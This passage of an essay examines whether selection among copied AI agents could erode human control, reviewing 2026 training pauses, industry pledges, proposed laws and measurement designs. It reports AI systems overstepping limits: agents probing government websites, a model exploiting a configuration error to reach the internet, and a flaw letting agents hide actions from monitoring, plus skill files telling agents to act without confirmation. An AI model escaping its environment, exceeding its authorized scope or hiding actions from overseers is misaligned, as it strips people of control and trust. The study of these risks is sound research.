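Several events in 2026 tested the AI industry's foresight. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked this second pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) linked it to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

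Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

These episodes show that some pauses are possible despite competition. The September pause was also useful because, according to The Straits Times, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the pause became public. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, disclosed weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that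 affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

A break-in, or something close to one, set off both pauses. Such an event is the nearest thing in AI to a smallpox rash, because a company could see it, date it and trace it to particular agents. Neither pause was a response to managers handing over more decisions, so they are weak evidence about whether people would stop the kind of trend that the moderate reading describes. Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear. Those pauses would also be reactions to problems that somebody has noticed.

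### What restraint costs

Companies were less willing to hold back when doing so threatened their position. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. OpenAI later said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

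Slowing down may shrink American companies' lead less than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and reuse methods that American laboratories have shown to work. If American companies released new models later, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from them. According to the article, limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

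Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company called the delay a precaution rather than a response to a specific security incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

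Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that new versions of its products came out in September and November as usual. The writer still believes the company delayed something, because it disclosed a delay in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. Investors may have concluded that caution is affordable, or that this caution was too small to matter, but the rise is hard to interpret because the shares also joined major indexes that day. In early September, when companies had already begun to slow down, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the field, not ad hoc decisions.

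### Promises and proposed laws

The American government has so far preferred promises from companies. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and review by an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

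These dates make it easier to tell whether the companies keep their word. But the accord's controls screen for hacking and biological or chemical threats, not for a decline in the number of decisions people make, so that decline could continue even if the companies complied fully.

Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, tests and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work.

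That waiting period would lengthen each AI generation. Suppose it added 90 days to the 74 days that have typically separated versions of Claude Opus. A variant with a 50% advantage that began as one in a thousand would then need between seven and eight years to reach half the population, instead of three and a half. Developers would do other work while they waited, so the actual delay would be shorter. The rule also wouldn't apply to an office that edits a prompt every week, and it wouldn't change which systems customers prefer.

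OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This argument is closer to the concern about gradual disempowerment than anything in the White House accord. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. So by December 2026 leading developers had met the first requirement for several dangers and partly met the second, but they were still asking others to solve the third.

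### Banning release or controlling every copy

The most widely supported remedy is a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues propose it, and Boudry endorses it even though he regards present AI as domesticated. But he is wary of the general principle that people should avoid any technology with an imaginable catastrophic outcome. He thinks that attitude delayed nuclear power and golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, and so caused avoidable deaths and blindness. He doesn't expect anybody to foresee every way feral AI might arise, so he also wants domesticated AIs to hunt it down.

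Few legitimate businesses need software that copies itself without permission, so banning it would disrupt little legitimate business. A ban would reduce the risk of an ecosystem scenario, in which AI reproduces whether or not people choose it, but it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk under the moderate reading, in which people do the copying and pay for it.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", because they expect any weaker control to favour AI that evades it.

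Lo and Zhao's example suggests that this demand is too strong. Their evaluators made mistakes 10% of the time and couldn't restrict systems that had escaped, yet a moderate penalty still favoured honest compliance, because escaping put a system at twice the disadvantage that complying did. Developers and governments can therefore do some good without perfect control, by protecting model parameters from theft, restricting access to large computers and reducing the disadvantage to a system of being helpful. Imperfect control does backfire when escape is easy, and the warning remains sound for AI that can easily copy itself, since one successful escape might then be enough.

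### A single power and its alternatives

Bostrom proposed in 2004 to stop evolution from eliminating everything that people value by changing which ways of life are fittest. For instance, taxing some and subsidizing others could let the valuable ones leave more successors. If any region refused to take part, the fitter and less valuable forms could grow there and eventually dominate the rest. He therefore argued that the policy might need a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

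Such a power could meet the third requirement, because it would have no rivals to fear, but it wouldn't automatically meet the others. A world government can overlook a trend or misjudge AI systems as easily as a national one, and its mistakes would affect the whole world. Bostrom acknowledged in a later essay that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. A tyrannical singleton would also disempower most people, but deliberately rather than through blind selection.

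Hendrycks proposes less concentrated remedies. He wants developers to design AIs' motives carefully and limit what AIs can do, and he wants institutions that reward cooperation. Human societies already restrain selfish members through courts, police and reputation, and he thinks groups of cooperating AIs could help restrain selfish ones. But the AIs doing the restraining would also vary and have successors. If people kept whichever of them reported the fewest problems, they would soon have AIs that reported very few problems, whether or not there were more to report.

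Competition can sometimes help spread responsible practices. Amodei says that Anthropic has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. The evidence is his own recollection, and he concedes that commercial pressure towards carelessness is very real and that leading the field in order to influence it speeds it up. But if he is right, developers can give a good practice a growth advantage without a world government, at least when skilled workers or customers care about it.

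Few workers are likely to choose an employer because its software asks for more approvals, so keeping that trait may require a common rule. If every bank had to let a person decide on large loans, none would lose customers to a domestic rival by doing so. Companies may not be legally allowed to agree on such rules themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a joint slowdown might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law would remove that doubt, but banks in countries without one could still offer faster loans.

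## Choosing the observations that would decide the question

A law could require a person to decide on every large loan, but bank staff could still approve whatever the software recommended. Somebody would have to measure what the staff did to know whether the law was working. The wider dispute about blind selection also needs measurements, because both sides can give plausible accounts of what markets reward and how people will respond. The five below would do the most to settle it, and none requires finding out what an AI wants.

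| What to find out | What to record | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do traits that give AI more influence pass to copies and increase copying? | Each deployment's ancestor, permissions, share of decisions without human sign-off, and number of successors | Copies keep these traits, and deployments with them leave more successors than similar ones without them | Copies lose the traits, or the traits make no difference to copying or reduce it |
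| How much AI reproduction happens without a human decision? | What started each new copy, and whether a person examined it and could have refused | A growing share of copies that nobody chose or examined | People examine nearly all copies and refuse those that would weaken their control |
| Do AI-run organizations outlast and outgrow comparable human-run ones? | Openings, closures, output, subsidies, branches and imitators | AI-run firms last longer and leave more branches without subsidies | There is no difference, or firms that keep human managers do better |
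| Does human influence fall where nobody chose that it should? | What people wanted, what happened, and who decided on each change | Influence falls in many places as a by-product of separate decisions | Influence holds steady, or falls only where people handed it over on purpose and can take it back |
| How long do people take to reverse an unwanted trend once they see it? | When people noticed it, agreed it was harmful, acted, and got back to the earlier level | Trends spread faster than people can reverse them | People reverse trends early, even at some cost |

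### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Some of the best data on inheritance come from "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs them. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to publish a change without confirmation. About one skill in 17 contained such a line, and 70.1% of the lines applied unconditionally. People who copy these skills rarely change the instructions about oversight. Just 2.4% of the families that carry such lines account for half of all the copies.

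So these traits pass on faithfully, but that doesn't show that they help a skill spread. A few popular files could dominate any collection of copied text, whatever instructions about oversight they contain. The data come from a record of every copy of each distinct skill file in public GitHub repositories, so researchers can compare how often people copy skills with and without these traits. They would have to compare skills that do similar jobs, because skills that run system commands or install software are more likely to include instructions not to ask, and people may copy them because they are useful. A copied file may also sit in a repository without any agent ever loading it.

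The direction of the trend isn't obvious either. In a sample of lines that contained phrases about oversight, 36.4% increased human control and 13.3% reduced it. A company could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning customers one of two versions of an assistant that differ only in how often they ask for approval. If customers given the version that asks less often renewed at a higher rate, the less frequent requests would be the cause.

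### Who decides on a new copy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and with agents that other developers had built on its models. Over three months, the longest Claude Code sessions (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and did so more often as they gained experience. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by the other developers' agents, and 0.8% of those agents' actions appeared irreversible.

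These figures describe what people allow agents to do. Most evaluations of autonomy test capability instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and a capable agent may have very little freedom. But the figures don't measure reproduction, since an agent can work alone for 45 minutes without copying itself. To measure reproduction, operators would have to log each time an agent started another agent, passed on altered instructions or chose which version to keep.

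They would also have to check whether human approval gave people any real control. A manager who approves 300 new copies in an hour has 12 seconds for each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a test in which evaluators slip in proposals that are wrong but harmless, see whether reviewers notice, and block the action before it takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request for approval as notification, not control, if the agent makes it only after doing something irreversible.

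A high rate of careful human approval would count against the strict reading and show that the ecosystem scenario is still some way off. It would count less against the moderate reading, because a buyer can examine a contract closely without considering its effect on society.

### Following firms from the day they open

One shop and one café can't show whether AI-run firms last longer. Suppose half of human-run firms survive five years and 60% of AI-run firms do. A study would need nearly 400 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

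Government business registers record when firms open and close, but they generally don't show whether people or AI make the decisions. Researchers could find this out by surveying new firms each year, then match each AI-run firm with human-run firms of the same age, size, trade and town. They would have to record subsidies, since a backer may keep a loss-making firm open for publicity. They should also include firms in which people and AI share the decisions, because competition would favour keeping people involved if those firms did best.

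The survey should also record whether owners have tried to replace or overrule their AI managers, and what happened when they did, because even a clear advantage for AI-run firms wouldn't show that anyone had lost control of them.

### Indicators of lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes economic, cultural and political indicators. The economic ones include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The paper also suggests tracking how much widely consumed content people still create, and how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand their laws. It gives no figures for these indicators, and most of them would rise with any increase in the use of AI, even if people kept control.

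*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, which suggests a better test. After a new government or company board changes a policy, researchers could check whether, and how quickly, the AI systems that carry it out change what they do. If the delay grew from one election to the next while the government's formal powers stayed the same, that would be evidence of lost influence. Researchers would then have to find out from contracts, minutes and interviews whether anybody had intended the loss.

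Other proposals measure something narrower. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for one person with an AI adviser. The index takes what the person could have achieved alone and subtracts what they can expect to achieve with the adviser, judging both by the person's original goals. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, compares the power of groups that shape AI or are affected by it, so it is better suited to showing that a company has gained power over its users than that AI has gained power over both. Even for military AI, where chains of command should make authority easier to trace, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for research to define gradual disempowerment formally.

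The most detailed figures on individuals come from *Who's in Charge?*. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

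At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Such risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Riskier topics became more popular over that year, but the rate rose within those topics too. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

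The ratings are better evidence about selection than the trend is. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment more often than to the average conversation, though their ratings were much lower when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. If developers train models on such ratings, behaviour that weakens users' judgement could become more common in later models. To test one step in that process, the researchers had Claude write up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then picked the response that scored best with a preference model, which developers use to steer training. The share of disempowering responses didn't change much, so although users seem to reward some disempowering behaviour, this preference model didn't strongly favour it.

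The study is far from measuring control of society, because someone who lets Claude script a breakup can still vote, change jobs or sue a company.

Asking people whether they feel less influential may fail to detect a real loss of influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is self-concealing, because culture shapes what people want and a changed population may not miss what it has lost. Researchers could partly address this by having people write down their goals in advance and comparing later outcomes with that record. Otherwise, someone defending the argument could explain away any survey in which people said they were content.

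### How quickly people undo a change

A two-year delay in responding may do no harm or great harm, depending on how fast the trend is growing. Suppose 1% of firms let AI approve its own spending, and the ratio of these firms to all others grows by 50% every three months. After two years, about a fifth of firms will have adopted the practice. If the ratio grows by 5% instead, only about 1.5% will have. Researchers should therefore record how fast each trend was growing as well as how long people took to reverse it.

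The cases mentioned so far range from OpenAI's September pause, which was over within weeks, to antibiotic resistance, which has persisted for decades. The informative cases for AI will be those in which people try to take back decisions that no accident has drawn attention to, even though doing so costs them money.

Operators could hold drills instead of waiting for such a case, with a company returning a randomly chosen task to its staff for a week. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists what to measure when an agent hands over to a person, including the time until someone acknowledges the request, the time until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the same department took a day to recover one year and a month the next, people would be losing the ability to take decisions back from AI agents, even if nobody wanted to yet.

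Slow recovery isn't the same as no recovery, so serious attempts at restoration that fail would be much stronger evidence than long delays.

### Dividing a trend between selection and design

Suppose a company runs AI agents in two configurations, one cautious and one independent. It records how many decisions each agent makes without human sign-off and how many successors it has.

| | Cautious | Independent | Whole fleet |
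|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet at the start | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Decisions without sign-off | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Successors per agent | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Share of the fleet after copying | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If neither configuration changes its behaviour, the new average is 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%. Selection has raised it by 4 percentage points. The Price equation gives the same increase. The covariance between successors and unsupervised decisions is 0.048, and dividing by the average of 1.2 successors gives 0.04.

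Now suppose the company observes an average of 55%. The total rise is 19 points, of which selection explains 4. The other 15 come from changes within lineages. For example, the share of decisions that each configuration makes alone might be 15 points higher than its predecessor's, at 35% and 75%. If the configurations had not changed, selection would have needed about six generations to raise the average to 55%, and could never have raised it above 60%, the highest share of any variant.

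The 15 points may well be the result of human design. A manager might have reviewed the agents' record and raised the amount they could spend without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate that they are reliable. If managers decided how much independence the whole fleet should have and could reverse the decision, then they aimed at the overall result and it wasn't blind selection, even if the decision turns out to be unwise.

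The equation can't establish this by itself. If the manager was copying rival companies that had won contracts by using less supervision, an analysis of companies instead of agents might attribute some of the same 15 points to selection. The 4 points aren't necessarily evidence of blind selection either. The company may have expanded the independent configuration because it wanted less human sign-off. Or the configuration may have spread because it was cheaper to run, in which case its independence was incidental.

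### An experiment with human overseers

Such doubts are hard to remove from commercial data, but an experiment could control the copying. It could use several dozen separate populations of AI agents, each handling loans, repairs and purchases for human volunteers in a simulated town. The volunteers would write down their goals at the start and earn real money according to how well the town met those goals. The agents' instructions would mention only the quality and cost of their work, not influence or staying in service.

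Each agent has a short file of instructions and permissions, which its copies inherit. Before the experiment, researchers write a list of small changes to this file. Some reduce human sign-off, some increase it and others don't affect it. Each new copy gets a change drawn at random from the list, so neither an engineer nor an agent chooses it. The underlying language model stays the same throughout, and the agents remember nothing from earlier rounds.

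In half of the populations, the volunteers renew or cancel each agent after every round, and copies of the renewed agents fill the vacancies, so these populations undergo selection on persistence. The other populations have the same pattern of unequal copying, but the computer chooses at random which agents are copied. If one agent leaves five successors in a selected population, a randomly chosen agent leaves five in its counterpart. Luck and turnover are similar in both, and the populations differ only in whether an agent's behaviour affects its survival.

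Half of the populations of each kind also have human overseers. They can see the records, withdraw variants, restore sign-off and change the rules for renewal, but slower service costs them money. At the end, the researchers order every town to return to its original level of human sign-off, and measure how long that takes and what it costs.

If unsupervised decisions became more common in the selected populations than in the random ones, selection would be the cause. If this happened even when overseers noticed it and tried to stop it, the evidence for the claim would be much stronger. If the change were easy to reverse, that would show that the mechanism was real but not catastrophic in these conditions. If human sign-off increased instead, selection would have protected people.

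To check whether planning mattered, the researchers could repeat the experiment with simple scripts that have the same permissions and record of copying but can't plan. If people lost control to the language models but not to the scripts, that would support the mixed reading.

The experiment would settle whether the mechanism works, but not whether it would work the same way in society, because volunteers can go home and nobody's food supply depends on the simulated town. The researchers could make it somewhat more realistic by running it for months, so that the overseers got out of practice at doing the agents' work. They should also publish in advance how large a rise and how slow a recovery would count as support, because otherwise both sides could easily interpret the results in their own favor.

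### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Human supervision of AI can decline for reasons other than selection. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have interrupted less because the agent made fewer mistakes, rather than because competition wore down supervision. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the wider shift towards automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves, which can happen without any variant losing out to another.

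Observers may also see intentions in behaviour that selection or copying explains. An agent that skips a safety check may seem to be evading its overseers when it has only loaded a popular skill containing an instruction to skip the check. Sanko and Tian note that most such instructions are there to let work continue without interruption. Blocking the behaviour can help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent pursuing influence may look for another route, while one following a copied instruction will probably stop or report an error. Observers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that behaviour which spread by selection can't involve planning, since selection can also favour agents that plan.

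Counting only survivors can make a weak effect look strong. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often, but this may be partly because people who disliked giving an agent so much freedom stopped using it. In that case, the mix of users changed more than individual users' behavior did. Similarly, a study that included only AI-run firms still open after five years would miss those that had failed and make AI management look safer than it was.

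The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that blind selection won't cause one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that blind selection will eventually disempower humans, but that even if it will, there was only a 2% chance of it happening by now. Seeing no catastrophe lowers the 50% to about 49.5%. A population of AIs can also stay mostly aligned for a human generation while heading toward a much lower level of alignment, as in Lo and Zhao's slower simulations.

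People who fear blind selection can misuse this argument by treating every year without a catastrophe as consistent with a hidden decline. But their claim also predicts effects that should be visible much earlier, such as AI that consults people less often being copied more. If careful studies kept failing to find this effect, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim than the absence of a catastrophe.
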